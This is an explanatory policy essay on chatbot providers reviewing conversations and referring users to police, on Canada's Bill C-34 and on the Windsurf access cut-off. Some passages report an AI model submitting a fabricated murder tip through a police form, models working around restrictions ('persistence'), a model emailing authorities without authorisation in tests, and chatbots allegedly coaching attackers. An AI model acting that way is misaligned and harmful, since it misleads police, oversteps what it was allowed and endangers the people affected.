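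The charge depends on section 836.10 of Florida's statutes, which covers written threats to kill or to carry out a mass shooting. The sender must transmit the threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A diary in a locked drawer would not normally meet that test. Prosecutors can argue that a Claude conversation does, because Anthropic's terms allow its staff to read it and a member of staff apparently did. On that argument, monitoring both revealed the offence and supplied the potential reader that the offence requires.

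A defence lawyer could answer that the woman never meant to communicate with anyone and had little reason to expect anyone to read what she typed into the chat window. The First Amendment may help her too. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must prove at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. A person who thinks nobody is listening may not have considered that risk.

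The referral could have been right even if the prosecution fails. Most people would worry if a friend's messages included a named target, a stated intention and a new gun. But a friend could call her before calling the police. Anthropic knew little about her beyond what she typed, and its referral brought armed deputies to her home. Preventing an attack may justify a police visit but not a felony charge, and Anthropic has no say in whether a referral leads to a visit or a charge.

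### A murder plan and a bomb threat

OpenAI has also reported users to law enforcement. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes a man who repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend and attack her family. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. If the summary is accurate, this case supports monitoring much more strongly than the Florida diary does, because it had an identifiable victim who might otherwise have had no warning.

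On 24 November 2026 a man in his forties in Namyangju, South Korea, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, told it that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic gave the messages and his user information to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. They traced his internet address and went to his home on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives and concluded that he posed no danger. *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026) reports that the police were still considering whether the law punishes words typed only to an AI.

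The visit came eight days after the threat. That is slow for an emergency, but a visit could still frighten a man who had lost his temper with a computer. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware article on the Florida arrest that counted at least three conversations that reached the police between August and early October. So few cases can't establish an error rate, especially since people hear only about referrals that reach the press.

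### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent false information to the police. In a test on 18 July, the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

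The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and no investigator had received it. In *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Stan (2026) reports that Claude models had also filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", its term for a model working around a restriction when it should stop.

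The Philadelphia tip differed from the referrals in San Francisco and Florida, where Anthropic decided to tell the police after a user wrote something alarming. In Philadelphia, the model made up a claim and submitted it through a public form. There was no user or suspicious conversation, and no employee chose to send the tip. This was a failure to control an AI agent, and it is not evidence of how accurately Anthropic's reviewers judge threats.

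Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, show why a person should approve each report. The model sometimes emailed the authorities about apparent wrongdoing when researchers gave it the tools and told it to act boldly. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation. Police who receive a tip in a provider's name also need a way to confirm that the company sent it.

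### How often would a referral be right?

The following calculation illustrates how much the rarity of real attacks could affect the accuracy of referrals. All its figures are hypothetical except the number of users, which OpenAI said in September 2026 was 1.2 billion a week.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and one in 10 million, or 120 people, is planning an attack. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 119 planners and 1.2 million people who are planning nothing. If reviewers then keep 90 per cent of the true cases and 0.1 per cent of the false ones, they would refer about 107 planners and 1,200 innocent people, so only about 8 per cent of referrals would be right.

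Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption changed | Planners referred | Innocent people referred | Referrals that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 107 | 1,200 | 8% |
| One user in a million is planning an attack | 1,069 | 1,200 | 47% |
| One user in 100 million is planning an attack | 11 | 1,200 | 1% |
| The detector catches only 80% of planners | 86 | 1,200 | 7% |
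| The detector wrongly flags 0.01% of other users | 107 | 120 | 47% |
| Reviewers keep 1% of false alarms | 107 | 12,000 | 1% |

The share of planners the detector catches hardly affects the last column, but it matters greatly to potential victims, because at 80 per cent the detector misses 24 planners instead of one. The share of referrals that are correct depends mainly on how rare planners are, how well the detector clears innocent people, and how well the reviewers do. A tenfold improvement in any one of these three has nearly the same effect.

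Nobody knows the first figure. It also depends on what counts as planning, since the Florida woman might be a false alarm in this table and still be guilty of making a threat. The assumption about reviewers is probably generous, because the only innocent conversations they see are ones that already looked dangerous to the software, and they often have no more context than the software had. The Google employee who reviewed a father's medical photographs of his son had the same problem.

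The workload suggests that real systems use stricter settings. Reviewing 1.2 million flags a week at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or full-time work for 2,500 people. OpenAI described its team as small. A company can reduce the load by raising the score a conversation needs before anyone reads it, but it will then miss more real planners.

An 8 per cent success rate means about eleven mistaken referrals for each correct one. Many people would accept eleven polite visits to stop one murder, but they would probably object to eleven arrests. The rate doesn't by itself make reporting wrong, but it is a strong argument for treating a referral as a reason to make inquiries rather than to presume guilt.

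### What outsiders can check

*AI Accomplices?*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines Anthropic's, Baidu's and Meta's public policies on violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper on 23 November 2026. Brinsa uses it to ask how a flagged conversation becomes a police report. He finds that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but don't specify who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. They also don't explain what happens to conversations that reviewers read and decide not to report.

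The same researchers, Aaronson and Moreno, had already compared OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026). They found that none of the four companies' websites named the person or body accountable for responsible AI. They also asked older and newer versions of each company's chatbot five questions, including how it handles a user in severe distress and whether the company shares user data. They acknowledge that a chatbot isn't designed to give verified information about its own systems. A user who asks Claude whether anyone will read the conversation may get a plausible answer that Anthropic's contract doesn't support.

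Companies have a fair reason to keep some details private, since a precise list of triggers would help people avoid them, but that doesn't justify withholding totals. A company could publish how many conversations its staff read, how many it referred to the police and how many of those the police found groundless, without revealing what triggers its classifiers. The EU already makes companies that scan messages for child abuse publish their error rates. Similar figures for threats could replace the guesses in the table.

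### Do people hold back when they know someone may be reading?

The best evidence on whether monitoring deters lawful use comes from other technologies. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance became news. Views had been rising, but then dropped suddenly and kept falling. Reading these articles was legal, so the pattern suggests that surveillance discouraged innocent curiosity. However, Penney could not observe why readers stayed away, and public interest in terrorism may have changed for other reasons.

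An experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) is closer to a conversation with a chatbot. Volunteers answered personal questions from an animated interviewer. The researchers told some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed sadness more openly. Their belief about whether a person was there made the difference, and a chatbot that might pass the conversation to a reviewer falls somewhere between these two situations.

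Neither study measures what ChatGPT or Claude users do after learning about police referrals. People can't hold back because of a practice they haven't heard of, and the Florida woman evidently didn't hold back. But her arrest made the practice better known, so some users with violent thoughts may now say nothing to a chatbot, including people who would never act on those thoughts and might have calmed down by talking. Others may hide their plans, which would make monitoring less effective as more people learn about it.

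In its stated policy of August 2025 on self-harm, OpenAI took seriously the risk that suicidal users may stop asking for help if they expect the police to arrive. The same concern applies to angry users, but their possible victims are other people, so the case for intervention is stronger. A clear notice in the chat window would probably make some users more guarded, but it would be fairer than letting them find out about the reviewers through an arrest.

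### The five answers for ChatGPT and Claude

1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** No. OpenAI and Anthropic can ban users who break their rules, and both do.
2. **May it read content?** Generally yes in the United States, under its own terms. Software checks conversations widely, while employees are supposed to read only certain ones. Some business customers have agreements that leave little for anyone to read.
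3. **Must it read content?** No. The companies choose to search for threats, cyberattacks and other misuse.
4. **Must it report what it finds?** American law requires reports of apparent child sexual exploitation. Reporting a planned shooting is generally the company's decision.
5. **Is it liable for what users do?** Courts have not settled this. Monitoring can prevent harm, but it also creates a record of what the company knew, which victims can use if it failed to act.

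## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and Canada's chatbot bill

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting but did not tell the police. Dozens of lawsuits now accuse the company of failing to warn anyone, and Canada's Parliament is considering a bill on how chatbots should respond to users who talk of suicide or violence.

### From a flagged account to the attack

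In June 2025 the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities". People then reviewed it, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to call the Canadian police. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence, but management decided against calling.

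OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only if there was an "imminent and credible" risk of serious physical harm to others, according to 1News (2026). The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. Requiring an imminent risk made it harder to justify referring users who talked about violence well in advance. Even if the user had already formed a plan in June 2025, an attack eight months away would hardly have counted as imminent.

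The attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard, and the 18-year-old attacker died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account despite its system for catching banned users who return. OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

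The letter also described new rules for police referrals. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. A user who may be about to commit violence can meet the criteria without having discussed the target, means and timing in a chat. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds OpenAI's automated systems use. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

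O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun several months earlier, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the attack. The timing could matter in court, because American judges generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury as proof of earlier negligence. That protection would not cover a change OpenAI made before 10 February. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had rechecked the accounts OpenAI banned under the old criteria.

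### What is established and what is alleged

OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged the account, had people review it, considered telling the police and decided not to. The *Journal* reported how many employees were involved, that they disagreed, and what part management played in the decision. Reviewers saw descriptions of violence, but nobody has shown that they saw a plan to attack this school. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that represents families, goes beyond the known facts in suggesting that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened".

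By early September 2026, 30 more plaintiffs had joined the litigation, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*). On 21 September, the province itself sued OpenAI in California, accusing it of failing to warn police about the attacker's ChatGPT activity (Blake, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*).

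A more serious accusation followed within days, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). No court has tested the accusation. If it is true, OpenAI's product contributed to the attack, and the plaintiffs would have less need to prove that the company had a duty to control or expose someone else.

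The plaintiffs must also show that a call to the police would have made a difference. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned to their owner. An officer who received OpenAI's tip could have connected it to this history, which OpenAI could not have known, and that is a strong argument for reporting. But the police already had some warning signs and had not prevented the attack, so nobody can be confident that one more would have been enough.

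### *Tarasoff* and the duty to warn

American negligence law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else. A customer who overhears a murder plot in a café and keeps quiet usually isn't liable to the victim's family. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

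Her parents sued. The court held that a therapist's special relationship with a patient can create a duty to other people. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

The court treated the campus police differently. It held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though they knew about the threat and had spoken to Poddar, because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

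Justice William Clark argued in dissent that the duty would discourage dangerous patients from seeking treatment or speaking freely, and so might increase violence. Some evidence supports his prediction. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicide rates by about 5 per cent. The comparison can't fully account for other differences between states, and using a chatbot differs from being treated by a therapist. But the study gives reason to doubt that a duty to report would necessarily save lives.

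### A company that has only the messages

A plaintiff who relies on *Tarasoff* must first show that OpenAI had a special relationship with the attacker. Some people use chatbots as therapists, and the company can monitor, steer or end a conversation. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, has never met them and doesn't agree to treat them. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court found no special relationship between a social networking site and a user who died after buying drugs through it. That site mostly passed messages between people, so the decision is weaker authority in a case about a chatbot, which takes part in the conversation itself. Still, a company that reads a few flagged messages resembles the campus police in *Tarasoff* more than the psychologist.

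The second difficulty is whether the attacker threatened an identifiable victim. In 1980 the California Supreme Court held that a county had no duty to warn when it released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. California's statute on therapists likewise requires a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The man in Florida who reportedly gave ChatGPT detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend would probably meet that test. Nothing public shows that the Tumbler Ridge attacker named a school or a person in June 2025. That lack of detail made the case hard for OpenAI's reviewers to judge, and it makes the lawsuit harder for the plaintiffs to win.

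If a court found a duty anyway, it would have to decide what reasonable care required. A therapist can ask a patient whether he owns a gun, listen to how he answers and see him again next week. OpenAI's reviewers had text, account details and perhaps a rough location. They couldn't question the user without revealing the review, and they had no professional standard for handling an ambiguous threat. Calling the police would have taken OpenAI little effort but could have harmed the user, and companies that were liable only for failing to report would report too often.

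Banning the attacker's account was a weak precaution. It stopped ChatGPT from helping through that account, but it also ended the conversation that had alerted OpenAI, and the attacker opened another account. A company that considers someone too dangerous to serve should at least ask whether anyone else needs to know, even if it often decides that no one does.

The plaintiffs have another argument that doesn't depend on comparing OpenAI to a therapist. Someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even without a duty to do so. OpenAI volunteered to look for violent users and decide which ones to report to the police. But this rule generally requires that the careless effort made the danger worse or that somebody relied on it, and few people in Tumbler Ridge could have relied on a review they had never heard of. Making a company liable merely because it looked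 for violent users would also recreate the problem in *Stratton Oakmont*.

Section 230 may not block these claims. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue a modelling website that allegedly knew two rapists were using it to find victims and did not warn her. The judges reasoned that a duty to warn did not treat the site as the publisher of anyone's posts. *Tarasoff* is California law, so a court may also have to decide whether it applies to deaths in Canada.

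### Florida State University and the prosecutors' letters

The complaint about the Florida State University shooting is mainly about ChatGPT's answers. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people on the Tallahassee campus, and prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said ChatGPT had advised the gunman on weapons and ammunition, and on when and where he would find the most people. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged a crime. It said it had identified the account after the shooting and given the information to the police.

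Uthmeier demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, and urged Florida's legislature to strengthen protections for children who use AI. His criminal investigation depends on a harder argument than a negligence suit does, because a criminal case usually requires proof of what somebody knew or intended. A prosecutor could not prove that a model answering a question about crowds intended to help commit a crime. A civil jury could still decide that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to detect where a series of such questions was leading.

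On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other AI companies a letter signed by 21 prosecutors, including all five New York City district attorneys. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the prosecutors want chatbots to refuse information that would help with gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. When a user shows an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user can't escape by calling the conversation role play. They also want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team, publish their firearm policies in one place, and keep auditing those policies.

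These requests have no legal force. The crisis protocol could work without anyone reading the chat, unlike human review and referral. If prosecutors pressed companies hard enough to search for threats, a defendant could argue that the search was really the government's, as with the railway drug tests in *Skinner*. A letter asking for meetings is probably far too little pressure to support that argument.

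### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) on 10 June 2026. Despite its name, the Act also covers AI chatbots. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would enforce it with penalties of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater.

The bill applies to publicly available chatbots that are "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship with a user. The law professor Michael Geist points out in *Everything All At Once* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all qualify, even though many people use them only for work. The government would later set the minimum number of users a chatbot must have to fall under the law, and could exempt systems that serve only certain purposes.

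Section 51 contains the most direct response to Tumbler Ridge. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is currently open and lets them talk to a person. Other sections require the operator to reduce the risk that its chatbot will encourage violence, pose as a doctor or manipulate users into emotional dependence.

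The interruption suits a suicidal user, who may want to talk to somebody, much better than someone planning a massacre, who has little reason to call a helpline. Section 51 doesn't require the chatbot to tell anyone else. It also applies only when the user expresses an intention, so someone who describes gun violence as fiction, as a dangerous user might, could avoid it. The bill doesn't specify how long the interruption must last or whether the conversation may resume.

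There will be false positives too. Medically assisted death is legal in Canada, and a patient who has arranged one may want help writing farewell letters. A chatbot that cut her off to recommend a suicide hotline would do her more harm than good, but the mistake would not lead to a police visit.

### Criteria, "if any", for calling the police

C-34 doesn't require chatbot operators to report threats. Under section 58, each operator must submit a digital safety plan to the Commission that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding when to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The words "if any" mean that an operator can have none. The operator must also state how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

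The operator must publish the plan but leave out the circumstances of individual referrals and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Canadians would still learn more than they know now, including whether a company waits for imminent danger before calling the police and, in most cases, how many times it called them. They would not necessarily learn how many referrals proved groundless, so they would struggle to tell a company that made 500 careless referrals from one that made 500 good ones.

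Section 17 goes further than the disclosure rules. It requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person. This threshold is much broader than OpenAI's old rule because it requires only suspicion of a risk and doesn't mention imminence. Before issuing the guidelines, the Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and it could recommend a narrower standard.

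Guidelines don't bind a company as a statute does, but a court could use them as evidence of whether a company took reasonable care, much as the court in *Tarasoff* used professional standards. A cautious company would then treat them as mandatory, and Canada could end up with something close to a duty to report without Parliament having voted for one.

The bill also postpones that vote. The minister must begin a review within three years of the relevant section coming into force, and then every five years. Each review must analyse how well companies' reporting works and recommend whether to make it compulsory. The minister has a year after completing a review to present the report to Parliament. Even if the law took effect in 2027, the first recommendation might not reach Parliament until 2031.

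### The 2024 bill and the laws of California and New York

Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act of 2024, was written for social media. It exempted private messages and did not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. It died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) notes that C-34 repeats much of C-63's first part, including both protections. But the exemption for private messages covers only features that let users send content to other users they choose, so it does not cover conversations with a regulated chatbot. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not put in a private message.

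C-34's chatbot rules resemble California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025. Both American laws grew out of worries about people, especially teenagers, who form attachments to chatbots.

| | Canada's C-34 (proposed) | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots? | Those capable of simulating a sustained relationship | Those capable of meeting social needs, with exceptions such as customer service | Those designed to simulate a sustained relationship |
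| What triggers a response? | Suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt others | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| What must happen? | Interruption and referral to live human help | Referral to a crisis service | Detection and referral to a crisis service |
| What must the operator disclose? | Police criteria, if any, and number of notifications | Its suicide protocol and, from July 2027, yearly crisis referrals | No comparable figures |
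| Who enforces it? | The new Commission | Injured users, through lawsuits | The state attorney general |

Neither American law requires a chatbot to respond to a threat against another person, and neither requires a call to the police. The laws would not have required any action on the messages OpenAI flagged in June 2025 unless the user had also talked about suicide. Canada's bill makes a considerable change by adding violence to the same mechanism, so that a rule for protecting the user is also meant to protect other people from the user.

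### Does an interrupt duty mean reading every message?

A chatbot can't interrupt a suicidal user unless some system detects that the user is suicidal. Nobody knows in advance which users will be, so the system has to check every conversation. New York's law explicitly mentions "detection", while C-34 only implies it.

Section 12 of C-34 provides that nothing in the Act requires an operator to "proactively search content" to identify harmful content. But the Act defines "harmful content" as seven categories, among them incitement to violence and material that induces a child to self-harm. An adult's statement to a chatbot that he wants to die fits none of them, so section 12 doesn't protect him from the search that section 51 makes necessary. A threat to shoot someone might count as incitement to violence, in which case the two sections conflict. The committee could fix this with an amendment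 that defines what kind of detection section 51 allows.

Software can do all the reading that section 51 requires. The model already processes every message to answer it, and the operator can train it to recognise a crisis and break off. A separate classifier could provide a second check. Neither has to save the result or show it to an employee, who could hardly intervene "immediately", as the section requires. In this narrow sense, the duty adds little to what the software already does with the text.

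Other parts of the bill give operators reasons to have people read conversations. An operator must assess how effective its measures are, explain how it did so, and keep records that show it is complying. Section 51 is also strict, because the measures it requires must actually cause an interruption, while the operator's other measures need only be "adequate" to reduce a risk. A company that shows it took due care has a defence. The easiest way to prove that the system works is to save real conversations and have people check them. A more private way is to test it on invented conversations, as Anthropic did when it evaluated Clio. The Commission should accept such tests, and could say so in its guidelines.

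Once a classifier flags a threat, the company will find it harder to do nothing. If the company keeps the result, a plaintiff can later ask why nobody looked at it, and the section 17 guidelines may suggest that somebody should have told the RCMP. C-34 would require companies to detect threats of violence but not to report them, which nearly reverses the American rule that companies must report child abuse material they find but need not search for it. Keeping detection separate from reporting will be difficult after another attack by someone whose chatbot had correctly recommended a helpline.

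Conversations could also reach the Commission. Under section 114, it must treat a user's chats as confidential if the operator has agreed with the user to keep them confidential, but even then it may disclose them in the public interest. Few operators of consumer chatbots make such a promise. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. That doesn't mean the bill violates them, but section 51 is relevant to both.

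### Transparency, compulsory reporting or no bill

Geist prefers public reporting policies to compulsory police reports. He argues that a duty to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance, and he credits the government with resisting calls for such a duty after Tumbler Ridge. He considers the chatbot duties themselves reasonable but objects to how broadly the bill defines a chatbot and how much it leaves to later regulations.

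Supporters of compulsory reporting can point out that about a dozen people at OpenAI discussed a possible danger to strangers in another country, and the private company's management made the decision under a rule the public had not approved. A statute would apply the same standard to every company and address the complaint that firms keep quiet to protect their reputations. Hosts in the EU already have a similar duty under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act. Privacy law probably did not stop OpenAI from reporting, since Canada's statute for private companies already lets them tell the police, on their own initiative, about information they reasonably believe relates to a crime that someone is about to commit.

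The reporting standard is hard to write. Requiring an identifiable victim and a credible plan would limit mistaken reports but might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. A standard that required only a suspected risk would probably have covered it, but would also cover many novelists, gamers and angry people. Nobody can choose sensibly between these standards without knowing how past referrals turned out. Geist's approach is therefore the better first step, but only if companies have to publish the results of their referrals as well as the number.

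The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group based in Calgary, opposes C-34, as it opposed C-63. Free speech critics of C-34 worry mainly about censorship by proxy, in which companies threatened with large fines remove lawful speech to be safe. Chatbot operators would have the same incentive, and their chatbots might break off any conversation that mentions death. Under the bill, social media companies need not limit expression unreasonably or disproportionately, but chatbot operators have no equivalent assurance. That omission is a good reason to amend the bill but a weaker reason to reject it, since the alternative is the present arrangement, in which companies already interrupt, read and report conversations under their own rules.

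Other groups want changes. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an "important first step" but said its value depends on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). OpenMedia, a digital-rights group, told the committee in November that the Commission should be more independent and that safety plans should have to protect users' rights (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

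*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. On 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and the committee will consider amendments in the new year. Much of the argument has been about a separate part of the bill that would bar children under 16 from social media accounts. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) explains that the minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments survive because the Liberal government has a majority. A Conservative MP told the House that the government estimates the regulator may need 12 to 18 months or more to begin work after the bill passes. Until then, OpenAI sets its own threshold for contacting police and can change it again without outside approval.

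### The five answers for Canada's chatbot bill

1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** No. The bill creates no right to an account and requires a chatbot to interrupt some conversations.
2. **May it read content?** Yes, within the limits of Canadian privacy law. The bill's exemption for private messages does not cover chatbots.
3. **Must it read content?** Software must in effect check every conversation for signs of suicide or serious violence. The bill does not require employees to read them.
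4. **Must it report what it finds?** Not threats of violence. An operator must disclose its criteria for notifying the police, if it has any, and the Commission must issue guidelines on when it should. Existing duties to report child sexual abuse material continue.
5. **Is it liable for what users do?** The bill penalises operators for failing in their own duties, not for a user's crime. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may decide whether a company that read the warning signs also owes something to the victims.

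## The proposal for AI neutrality and the Windsurf cut-off

Canada's bill is about people who talk to chatbots, but model providers also sell access to businesses that build products on the models. The most developed proposal for giving providers a carrier's duties concerns those sales. Its main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose program helps people write software. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude after press reports that OpenAI was buying the company.

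### Less than five days' notice

By April 2025 Windsurf had revenue of about $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. Early in May the press reported a deal. Within a month, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would stop supplying several Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of "less than five days of notice" and said Anthropic had cut off nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought from it directly, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. He said "we wanted to pay them for the full capacity" (Zeff 2025, *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*). Windsurf also said it did not get direct access to the newer Claude 4 models on launch day, when rival coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it (American Bazaar).

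Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reports about OpenAI were the main reason for the cut-off. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

The OpenAI reports explain why Windsurf had to bear the shortage when other coding tools did not. The shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain that difference. Anthropic had another possible motive that Kaplan did not mention, because it had been selling its own coding agent, Claude Code, since February. The evidence for that motive is only circumstantial.

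The cut-off was partial. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude Sonnet 4 by buying access from Anthropic and entering their own key, and Windsurf could look for other companies that hosted the older models. Some frustrated users left for competitors anyway. The sale to OpenAI then fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained. By the end of 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default was again based on Claude.

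Anthropic disrupted the business of its customer Windsurf over a takeover that never happened. The episode shows that a provider can do serious damage within a week, even to a customer with alternatives, but not that it can destroy such a customer, since Windsurf's product survived.

A similar dispute could easily happen again. In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted access to Claude for xAI, a rival developer that was using it through Anthropic's customer Cursor. By May, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, xAI's owner, SpaceX, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor.

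### What the Vanderbilt bill would forbid

Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan use Windsurf as the case study in *AI Neutrality*, their January 2026 report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They call Anthropic's power over its customers a "kill switch" and want Congress to restrict it. An appendix contains sample wording for a statute.

The sample bill would cover anyone who offers a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) over interstate or foreign communications, along with any company that controls the provider. It sets no minimum size for providers, so a start-up selling access to one small model would have the same duties as Google. Its definition of a foundation model is broad enough to include a spam filter, because it covers any component that uses machine learning or statistics to produce outputs from inputs.

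The central rule copies the ban on unjust or unreasonable discrimination in section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934. A provider could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated customers" in price, including discounts and free trials, or in service, including speed, reliability, usage limits and access to particular versions of a model. A provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not themselves discriminate unreasonably.

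The bill would also ban some practices outright. A provider could not make customers take an unnecessary product along with the model, or charge them for switching to a rival's model or using several at once. When computing power was short, it could not favour its own products or companies it had invested in. It also could not use confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app. It would have to publish its prices, its policies on denying service and its rules for setting priorities among customers.

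Ramzanali and Rajan leave open which agency would enforce the law. They prefer a statute to the other routes they consider. The Federal Trade Commission could try to write a similar rule under its existing powers, but they expect a court challenge, and antitrust suits would have to proceed company by company. Europe's Digital Markets Act already stops the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

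The sample bill has no equivalent of section 201 of the 1934 Act, which requires telephone companies to provide service. A provider that refused the same thing to everyone would therefore comply with the bill.

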